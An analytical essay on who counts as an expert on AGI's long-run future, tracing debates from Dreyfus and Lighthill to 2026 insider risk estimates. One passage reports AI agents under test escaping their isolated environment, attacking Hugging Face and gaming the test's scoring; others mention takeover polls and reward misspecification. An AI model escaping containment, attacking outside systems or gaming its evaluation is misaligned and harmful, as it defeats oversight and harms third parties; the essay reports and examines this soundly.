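# Who counts as an expert on the long-run future of artificial general intelligence

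## What would make someone an expert on a technology that does not yet exist?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. People who write about its long-run future expect anything from lasting prosperity to human extinction, and they also disagree about whom to ask. Engineers who build AI systems understand the technology, but philosophers, economists, historians and forecasters each know something that most engineers do not, and the outcome will affect the public.

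Arguments about who counts as an expert often confuse accuracy with standing, the right to be consulted. Calling someone an expert is a claim only about accuracy. An illustrator whose trade AI might end has a claim to be consulted, even if she cannot predict anything about AI. If a forecaster has a good method, there is reason to believe him even when the outcome will never affect him. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) made this distinction for technical decisions in general. They argued that people with a stake in a decision keep their political rights, but that those rights play a different role from the authority that comes with specialist experience.

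### The terms and the five questions

Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI and so whether a forecast has come true. Researchers who survey opinion often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that does most or all human work at least as well as people, though the wording differs by survey. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Someone can expect HLMI within decades and doubt that superintelligence will ever follow, so two people who seem to disagree about "AGI" may be using the term for different systems.

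"The long-run prospects of AGI" also bundles together at least five questions:

- Is AGI feasible? This depends on computer science and on what intelligence requires.
- When might it come? Technical progress matters here, but so do money, hardware and politics.
- How would such systems behave? The answer turns on how their makers train them and on what goals, if any, they end up pursuing.
- How would society respond? Governments, firms and voters would all react, and their reactions would change the outcome.
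- Which outcomes would be good? This is a question of value, and no measurement of the world settles it alone.

Someone who predicts that AGI will end in disaster has taken a position on most of these questions. The prediction depends on AGI being possible, the systems behaving badly and society failing to contain them, so a mistake about any of these can make it wrong. A person who knows a great deal about one question can still be wrong about the others.

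### Muehlhauser's search for the relevant experts

When Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He believed that the long-term impact of AGI would most likely be extremely bad. He wanted to know whether the experts disagreed with him, so he had to work out who the experts were.

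Muehlhauser doubted that AI researchers, the obvious candidates, were the right people to ask, although a then-unpublished poll of the hundred most-cited authors in the field suggested that his own view differed somewhat from theirs. His impression in 2014 was that they knew a lot about current methods, especially within their own subfields, but had usually not thought or read much about long-term effects. He offered no data to support this impression.

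The alternative was to ask "AGI impact experts", people who specialise in the long-run question. Muehlhauser found no standard credential for them. He also knew of no special track record they had in forecasting either long-term AI outcomes or short-term events in politics and technology. Superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments) had such a record on short-term events. Muehlhauser considered himself a plausible member of the expert group and acknowledged that the same shortcomings applied to him. He also worried about selection effects, since people who think AGI is far off seldom build careers on it.

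A comparison with religion shows that changing who counts as an expert can reverse the majority expert opinion, even if the arguments stay the same. Muehlhauser reasoned that if the experts on God's existence are the scholars who specialise in arguments about it, then most of them are probably theists and an atheist is a contrarian. If the experts are instead philosophers and physicists, the majority are atheists, and he cites a survey in which about 73% of philosophers were.

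Even a group that looks well defined can give unstable answers. Muehlhauser points to two polls, taken at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics held two years apart, that included the same question about when a working and useful quantum computer would arrive. At the earlier conference, 42% said 10 to 25 years and nobody said 50 to 100. At the later one, 22% said 10 to 25 years and 21% said 50 to 100. Two years of news might explain part of the shift, but a difference in who attended seems at least as likely an explanation.

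One reader commented on Muehlhauser's post that he had defined the relevant experts too narrowly. The reader argued that the belief that AGI will be catastrophic is also a belief about humanity's long-term future, and that it conflicts with much else that intelligent people believe about that future. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether the Bible gives a correct account of God should ask experts on religion in general, not only experts on the Bible. The point is a good one, but the commenter conceded that nobody can say who the experts on the long-term future are, and listed politicians, historians, economists and philosophers as candidates, with superforecasters as perhaps the best. Like the AGI specialists, these groups lack a demonstrated record, except for the superforecasters, whose record covers short-run questions.

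When Muehlhauser can find no obvious and trustworthy expert group, he stops trying to work out whether his view is contrarian and stays quite uncertain about it. He also considered Nick Beckstead's proposal to ask what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would think if they had one's evidence, but suspected it might be even harder to use.

### Knowing the arguments and getting the answers right

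Muehlhauser called the AGI specialists "scholastic experts". They know the usual arguments and evidence on the question but have no record of answering it correctly. He contrasted them with performance experts, who reliably do better than others on representative tasks in their domain. One example is a chess grandmaster, whose results anyone can check.

The psychologists Weiss and Shanteau (2012), in *Decloaking the privileged expert*, describe a similar divide across the professions. Athletes and plumbers have to perform well to keep their status, while "privileged experts" keep theirs through education or experience, and hardly anyone checks whether their assessments and predictions are correct. Weiss and Shanteau attribute this lack of checking to the widespread but mistaken belief that expertise in one task generalises to others. They propose replacing the privilege with temporary certificates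 for specific tasks, based on performance.

It is hard to see how anyone could certify expertise on the long-run future of AGI. In *Who's the Best?* (2014), Weiss and Shanteau compare a judge to a measuring instrument, which should have three properties: discrimination (it gives different readings for different cases), consistency (it gives the same reading for the same case) and validity (its readings are correct). Testing validity requires knowing the right answer, which is usually difficult to establish, so they proposed the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, which combines only discrimination and consistency. The index could reveal a careless AGI forecaster, but a good score would not show that a forecaster is accurate. Someone could assign 5% to one scenario and 60% to another, repeat both numbers a month later, and be wrong about both.

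Whether a scholastic expert deserves a special hearing depends on what expertise is for. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2018) sets a different standard, under which experts in a field have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions "reliably or responsibly" and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken. Because answering responsibly can be enough, someone who has mastered the evidence about AGI might qualify without ever having made a successful forecast, whereas nobody yet qualifies by the performance standard. Much of the disagreement over who is an expert on AGI comes from switching between these two meanings. A scholastic expert can tell an outsider which arguments exist and where they have failed, but this gives no assurance that the expert's own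 probability estimates are any good.

### Questions that belong to several fields

Ballantyne writes mainly about "epistemic trespassers", people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects.

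Pauling's error is easy to spot because he clearly stepped outside his own field. Ballantyne thinks the danger is subtler with "hybridized questions", which need evidence or techniques from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have part of the answer to what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. How society would respond to AGI is surely a hybridized question too.

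Ballantyne examines three defences that experts might offer for making claims outside their own field. An AI researcher who confidently predicts mass unemployment would have to claim that labour economics has nothing relevant to add, that technical knowledge of AI is enough to settle the matter, or that skill in machine learning carries over to economics. Ballantyne thinks such defences rarely hold up. He cites a long line of psychological research against the idea that skills carry over, including an experiment in which people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. A philosopher who makes confident claims about what neural networks can never do would need one of the same three defences, with the fields reversed.

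Some philosophers find this too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that outsiders are justified in judging questions in another field only if they also have a refined sense of whom to defer to and how far.

Pauling could have deferred to oncologists, but someone who forecasts the whole course of AGI has no equivalent experts to defer to. Each of the five questions has people who know something about it, but nobody is an expert on all of them combined, so anyone who gives an overall forecast is trespassing in at least one field. Ballantyne advises people never to trespass alone and to test their answers on colleagues from the other fields. He concedes that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a colleague fairly represents the evidence in that colleague's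 field, which is a serious problem for AGI forecasts.

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that someone might gain in a neighbouring field. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss it competently without doing it. Collins himself is the model case of interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he was joining in their technical conversations. A reviewer in American Scientist noted that he could neither perform the experiments nor work through the mathematics. Yet in 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to build detectors four kilometres long. He based his case on the arguments of a disaffected scientist from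 the project.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, go further and conjecture that someone who learned a field only by talking with its practitioners could, in principle, match them in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. If it is even roughly right, a philosopher or economist who spends years among AI researchers could become about as good as they are at judging technical claims about AI. A few months of reading would not be enough. Collins and Evans suggest that this understanding decays without regular contact with practitioners, and they warn against claiming such expertise as a licence to join technical debates when nobody has established that the person has it.

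In their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans argue that scientists have nothing special to offer on technical decisions outside their own specialisms, where they are in the same position as other citizens. They add that scientists just outside a dispute tend to feel more certain about it than those inside, because they learn about it from summaries that leave out the doubts.

Learning to talk knowledgeably about a kind of work presupposes that somebody is doing it. People train large AI models, and others can learn to talk about that work, but nobody has yet guided a society through the long-run effects of AGI. A person could become fluent in discussing those effects and still have learned only from others who have never seen them.

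### What forecasters of the weather have and forecasters of AGI lack

Experience makes someone's intuitive judgement trustworthy only under two conditions, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The environment must be regular enough to offer stable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. How sure the expert feels is an unreliable guide to whether their judgement can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals get it right, and they were surprised to find that they agreed most of the time.

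The atmosphere is complicated, but it has repeating patterns that weather forecasters can learn. They also get quick feedback. A forecaster who expects rain tomorrow knows by tomorrow evening whether it rained, and can try again the next day. Even so, Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than they predict hail.

Someone who forecasts in 2026 how AGI will have changed the world by 2070 has no completed transition to AGI to learn from, so they can't know which features of present systems or institutions are associated with good outcomes and which with bad ones. They will get feedback only once, after most of their career is over, and nobody will be left to learn from a correct forecast of human extinction. Kahneman and Klein place long-term forecasts of political events, to a good approximation, in a "zero-validity" environment, citing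 Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. AGI forecasts include political forecasts of this kind and also involve an unfamiliar technology.

Statistical models cannot easily replace expert judgment here. Kahneman and Klein agree that simple algorithms often beat human judges where the cues are weak. But an algorithm needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases, and conditions that will not soon make it obsolete. The long-run future of AGI offers very little of any of these.

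The two conditions concern intuition, the judgement that comes to mind without explicit reasoning. They do not count against an argument whose steps other people can inspect, or an experiment that others can repeat. This limit matters because much of the debate about AGI consists of explicit argument. Still, most such arguments rely somewhere on a premise that nobody can derive or test, such as how likely rival companies are to slow down together, and that premise is a matter of judgement.

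Some of the five questions fare better than others. Researchers can test how present AI systems behave, and they find out within months whether a prediction about the next generation was right. This feedback can build skill at short-range technical forecasts, but it can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and they observe that such people and those watching them have difficulty seeing where the skill stops. Prompt feedback on short-term judgements builds confidence that spreads to long-term ones, where feedback is slow, sparse and ambiguous. An AI researcher who has been right about the last three models may feel just as sure about the next forty years. On the question of which outcomes would be good, a track record like a weather forecaster's is impossible, because no later event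 could show who had judged correctly.

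## How has the dispute over who may speak run since the 1960s?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, would prove an important new mathematical theorem and would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Few people knew more than Simon about programming a computer to reason, but the best-known attack on his predictions came from a philosopher with no technical background in the field.

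### Dreyfus and the MIT researchers

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's predictions with the results. Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a centre of AI research. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, published his paper. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found the same sequence of early success, bold claims and unexpected difficulties. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little result. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten the chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues. Dreyfus compared AI researchers with alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

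Dreyfus also argued that the difficulties arose because digital computers lack people's ability to notice what is relevant without listing everything that might be. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its form, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A digital computer must either leave out such possibilities, and sometimes miss the one that matters, or go on checking them forever. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could manage tasks with simple, explicit rules but not natural language, and that the field was already near its limit. He allowed that a quite different machine, more like a brain, might do better.

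The fullest reply came from Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo from MIT's AI group. Papert, a mathematician, objected that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, without checking the arguments. He said that he did not care about the conclusions himself. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of early work, which might by itself explain why he saw early success followed by stagnation. He had also cited a robot that needed minutes to pick up a block as a sign that machines would struggle to play ping-pong. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that slightly different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second.

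Papert also answered the racing example, arguing that a machine that ignores some factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will any other person. In his view, Dreyfus had proved that computers could not have infallible intelligence, which nobody has, and then criticised researchers as if he had proved that computers could not have ordinary intelligence. Papert later arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a new program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that when he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, he was describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

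One episode in the memo shows how an error can spread when people trust a reputed expert. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. Huston Smith, another MIT professor, relied on this colleague "who is reputed to be an expert on computers" and repeated the claim in a manuscript about the differences between natural and artificial intelligence. Papert pointed out that any of his first-year students could have shown Smith that it was absurd. With five legal moves at each turn, looking twenty moves ahead means examining about 95 trillion sequences. At one microsecond per sequence, a computer would take three years to choose a single move.

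Papert called Dreyfus an example of the "amateur scientist", someone who judges a field by its finished products because he cannot follow the work behind them. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this kind of argument "boundary work", meaning scientists' efforts to describe science in ways that exclude certain people or activities, typically when authority, money or independence is at stake. One of his cases is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science and described it differently depending on his rivals. He stressed its usefulness and its basis in observation when they were clergymen, but theory and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when they were engineers.

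An argument can be boundary work and still be right. Papert was defending his field's authority, and most of his technical corrections were sound. Dreyfus did boundary work too, because comparing AI with alchemy puts the whole field outside science.

The quarrel was also about prestige. Simon complained that RAND's name gave the paper prestige it did not deserve, although RAND had printed a notice that the views were the author's alone. Dreyfus later recalled that AI researchers at MIT did not dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who disagreed with Dreyfus, made a point of eating with him because he thought his colleagues were behaving badly.

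Dreyfus was right about the predictions. Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967, two months before the date on Papert's memo, and no computer was close to winning the world chess title. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Yet Papert insisted that the leaders of the field, Simon in particular, were more likely to understate their achievements in public than to exaggerate them. Dreyfus was also right that ambiguity would be a severe problem for programs built from explicit rules. Papert came close to a concession here when he accepted that Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a philosopher Dreyfus drew on, had seen weaknesses in crude models of human behaviour that should have given some naive AI enthusiasts pause.

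Papert was right about the limits of digital computers. He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from a few small early ones and never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. Digital computers now translate everyday prose, which Dreyfus had said was beyond them. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer whose individual components did not carry out simple, easily described functions. Artificial neural networks fit that description quite well, but they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus thought impossible. Papert's technical knowledge made him the better judge of why a particular program or robot was slow, but it is much less clear that such knowledge helped anyone predict how far the field would get in ten years.

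### An outsider with a commission

Unlike Dreyfus, who acted on his own authority, James Lighthill had an official commission when he judged the field five years after Papert's memo. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, wanted an independent assessment of AI and chose someone from outside the field. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow.

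His report divided AI into three parts. He approved of two of them, advanced automation and the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. The third, which he called building robots, was supposed to connect the other two, and he thought it had failed. He put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method which works on a toy example becomes useless on a real one. British support for AI research shrank in the years after the report.

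Researchers answered Lighthill on television. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists Donald Michie, John McCarthy and Richard Gregory among the participants in the BBC debates. Michie led AI research at Edinburgh, and McCarthy had helped to found the field in the United States. McCarthy mainly objected that Lighthill had left out AI's actual subject, the study of intelligence itself, whether in a brain or a machine. He placed this study between engineering and biology, and argued that someone who did not recognise it could hardly assess its progress.

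There was a reasonable case for choosing Lighthill, because he had no laboratory or reputation in AI to protect, whereas everyone qualified by experience had an interest in the answer. But he had to learn the field quickly, from reading and conversation. He still identified a real obstacle: the early methods gave impressive results on small examples but would not scale up. The AI researcher Vincent Conitzer agrees with this diagnosis in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). However, a funding council can't infer whether somebody will find better methods from a good diagnosis of why current ones fail.

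### Two polls of the insiders

Michie had evidence from the time of the Lighthill affair that people inside the field did not share a view, though disputes of this kind tend to assume that they do. In 1972 he asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence how many years it would take to produce computing with "intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers who later ran their own survey, reproduce the results from Michie's graph as 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages, in which case 62 of the 67 answered.

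Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and some said overwhelming. Michie gave no exact numbers, and he asked the question without setting a date or defining a takeover. Still, a large share of the specialists he asked in 1972 did not dismiss the idea, so it did not enter the field through philosophers and celebrities forty years later.

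The next poll found much more scepticism. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, on the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop that gave the field its name. The participants included many prominent researchers, every living member of the original workshop, some graduate students and a few theoreticians. They voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results from the organisers, 41% of the 123 voters said never and another 41% said in more than fifty years. About 7% expected it within 25 years.

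The wording probably mattered a great deal. The phrase "every other aspect" is demanding, and some voters may have been thinking of emotion or consciousness. On the same day, the organisers also asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 14% of 110 voters said never. Michie had asked about adult-level intelligence, so the two polls do not show that AI researchers as a group lost confidence between 1972 and 2006. But they do show that neither an optimist nor a sceptic could claim to speak for the field.

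### "They don't work in AI"

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in a newspaper article that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They wrote the article with Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. One of his main concerns was an intelligence explosion, in which a machine more intelligent than its makers designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Elon Musk and Bill Gates also warned about AI, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping it beneficial.

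Most newspapers reported this as a story about Hawking, Musk and Gates, so the obvious reply was that none of them was an AI researcher. Popular Science ran a headline to the effect that Gates feared AI but AI researchers knew better. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in a 2017 interview that the people who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought human-level AI too distant to be worth his time. Ariel Conn (2015) reported in *The AI Wars* that Ng, at a machine learning conference in December 2015, compared worrying about it to worrying about the difficulties of travel to the star Alpha Centauri.

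Brooks and Ng claimed both that the worried people were not experts and that the worry was mistaken. The first claim was wrong as a generalisation. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander compiled a list of prominent AI researchers who had made strong statements about either extreme risk from superintelligent AI or its arrival fairly soon. He included only senior professors with highly cited papers and respected figures in industry. Besides the pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the list had ten names, including Russell, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

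The list refuted the claim that real AI researchers never worry, but it could not show how common the worry was, because Alexander had chosen the names for their opinions. Not everyone on it was alarmed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Alexander feared that readers would take the list as evidence of two hostile camps. He thought most sceptics and worriers agreed that a few capable people should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic, and that they differed mainly over urgency.

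Conn reached a similar conclusion about the December 2015 debate. Legg argued there that if society was approaching so large a transition, it was only responsible to prepare. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, did not want to discuss human-level intelligence because he did not know what the term meant. Even Ng was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI. However, Alexander and Conn both had reasons to find agreement. Alexander wanted people to take the risk seriously, and Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk and had distributed Musk's money.

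The reception was less friendly in February 2016, when the main American AI conference, in Phoenix, invited Bostrom to speak. Conitzer, who was there, saw researchers complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve, much as Simon had complained about RAND. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a supportive laugh when he called the talk blissfully free of data, though he immediately conceded that this was due to the problem itself. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the association that ran the conference, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

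Conitzer attributes this coolness to the field's history. At least twice, researchers had promised too much, disappointed their sponsors and lost funding, in periods known as AI winters. They learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many in machine learning stopped calling their work AI at all. Conitzer is describing boundary work, though he does not use the term. Money was also at stake. During the conference, speakers at another scientific meeting called for 10% of AI research funding to go to studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer held one of the Musk-funded grants, so he was not neutral, but he was explaining his colleagues' caution rather than attacking it.

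Conitzer's account also gives reason to be cautious about relying on insiders' judgement. Most AI and machine learning researchers had dismissed the line of work that became deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, until the few who persisted began to get striking results. He reasoned that if the field could be so wrong about its own most promising method, predictions to the end of the century seem humanly impossible, an objection that applies to confident sceptics as much as to Bostrom.

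Later in 2016 Etzioni asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title reserved for distinguished researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

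Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell correctly replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger. A person can expect superintelligence in forty years and still worry about it today, and Bostrom had never argued that it was near. The answer "more than 25 years" also groups someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 with someone who expects it in 2500. The poll did establish that hardly any of the fellows who replied thought it was close. Etzioni had also decided who counted as an expert by choosing to poll the fellows, who tend to be senior people honoured for work done years earlier.

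### Leading builders on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the few who had persisted with neural networks. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with LeCun. In May 2023 Hinton left Google over fears about the future of AI. Later that month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

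Nobody could say that Hinton did not work in AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and John Severini, 2025) describes how quickly the statement took effect. Within two weeks António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, proposed steps towards the global governance of AI, because, he said, the alarm was loudest from the developers who had designed the technology. Sceptics in 2015 had instead cited the people who build AI as a reason to ignore the warnings.

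Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the uniform view of experts when experts were deeply divided. LeCun, who had the same award and much the same training as Hinton and Bengio, continued to reject the idea that AI threatened human survival. The statement also had the same limitation as Alexander's list. People who disagreed did not sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of the proportion of researchers who agreed.

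Because there were famous builders on both sides, critics could no longer rely on credentials and questioned motives instead. Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, divided the pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists, including chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticized the techno-optimists, tracing their vision to a political ideology with links to eugenics. Others complained that people already affected by AI had no voice in the discussion.

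A person can have a financial interest in a warning and still be right, so these accusations don't show who is right about AI. They do affect how much an outsider should trust someone's word alone. Andreessen's argument applies well to a company head who wants rules that competitors would struggle to meet, but poorly to Hinton, who had just quit his job at such a company. The same objection applied to Andreessen, an investor who stood to lose money from strict regulation.

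Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, a less flattering explanation than either side gave, and said that he was worried because he was "mildly depressed". They take this as support for their wider argument that much of the disagreement over whether AGI will transform society comes from beliefs about history and technological change, such as how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and whether progress will keep accelerating. Knowledge of present AI systems cannot settle these matters, so they want a broader definition of who counts as an expert. Fisher and Severini work in a department of government, and their conclusion enlarges the role of scholars like themselves. In Gieryn's terms, this too is boundary work, in this case an attempt to open up a field.

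By 2026 the position of people who build AI had changed again. Employees of AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September Hinton and Bengio published a paper on an intelligence explosion with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Ten years earlier, researchers in Phoenix had objected to giving Bostrom a platform to discuss the same idea. Who wrote the paper doesn't make an intelligence explosion any more likely, and the employees who signed the letter may differ from colleagues who didn't. But critics can no longer say that the people who take the idea seriously have never built an AI system. They would have to argue that experience of building AI systems isn't evidence about where AI will lead, and then they could not consistently cite Brooks, Ng and LeCun as authorities on the other side.

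## Does building AI systems qualify someone to judge AI's long-run future?

Technical researchers design, train, test or analyse AI systems for a living, so they have seen such systems fail and often know why. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around the scoring, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech press report. A technical researcher would recognise a familiar fault, in which a system gets a high score in a way its makers never wanted, where a newspaper reader could easily see malice.

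Stuart Russell describes the general problem by saying that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that presented his description to AI researchers. Of those asked about it, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. How AGI would behave depends a great deal on whether engineers can fix this problem, and the people who have tried know things that nobody else does.

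Technical skill also helps people tell progress from publicity. When a company announces a record score, a researcher knows to ask whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, how many attempts the model had, and what extra software it used. Papert used the same kind of knowledge to criticize Dreyfus.

### The argument from access

People inside the leading companies also have the advantage of seeing models before release. An outsider who judges AI by the products on sale may be months behind. After the attack on Hugging Face, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, could study what the agents had written to each other because OpenAI invited them to.

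In September 2026, inside access to AI companies became a prominent argument for taking the risk of extinction seriously. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, echoed his concerns. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

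If unreleased models contained decisive evidence, the people who had seen them should roughly agree. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Comparing these figures directly exaggerates the disagreement because they answer different questions, but they do not appear to reflect a common estimate.

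Irving has also given a reason to doubt that access could settle the matter. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he argues that we won't have those answers until it's too late, though he still gives his 50% estimate. If he is right, no amount of time with an unreleased model will supply them. Early access gives someone a lead of months, which helps a lot in predicting what AI will do next year but very little in predicting what the world will look like in 2070.

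In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific, as though he knew something the rest of us don't, when no data support it. She is right about the number. Hubinger may still have good reasons to be worried, but a listener has to ask for them because the percentage doesn't include them. Heidy Khlaaf, herself a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

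The insiders who speak in public are also an unusual group. Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania reported on the series. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. It isn't obvious which way viewers should correct for that, because an employee has reason both to play down the danger of her employer's product and to make it sound powerful.

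### What the work does not teach

Most technical researchers work on a small part of AI, and few have spent much time on its long-term consequences. In a 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts. These figures support Muehlhauser's impression of the field, at least as of 2023.

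Questions about the long run also require knowledge from outside computer science. Some researchers fear that an AI system could design a virus that kills everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that the sequence, temperature, order of assembly and environment all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. He thinks an attempt would more likely fail than work. His argument doesn't rule out that a superintelligence could succeed, but someone who has only trained neural networks is poorly placed to judge how hard it would be.

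Training a model doesn't teach anyone how a parliament or a hospital will respond to it, and researchers don't get the quick feedback on such questions that they get on their experiments.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted evidence of what technical researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run four surveys since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Of those contacted, 15% (2,778 people) replied. The paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

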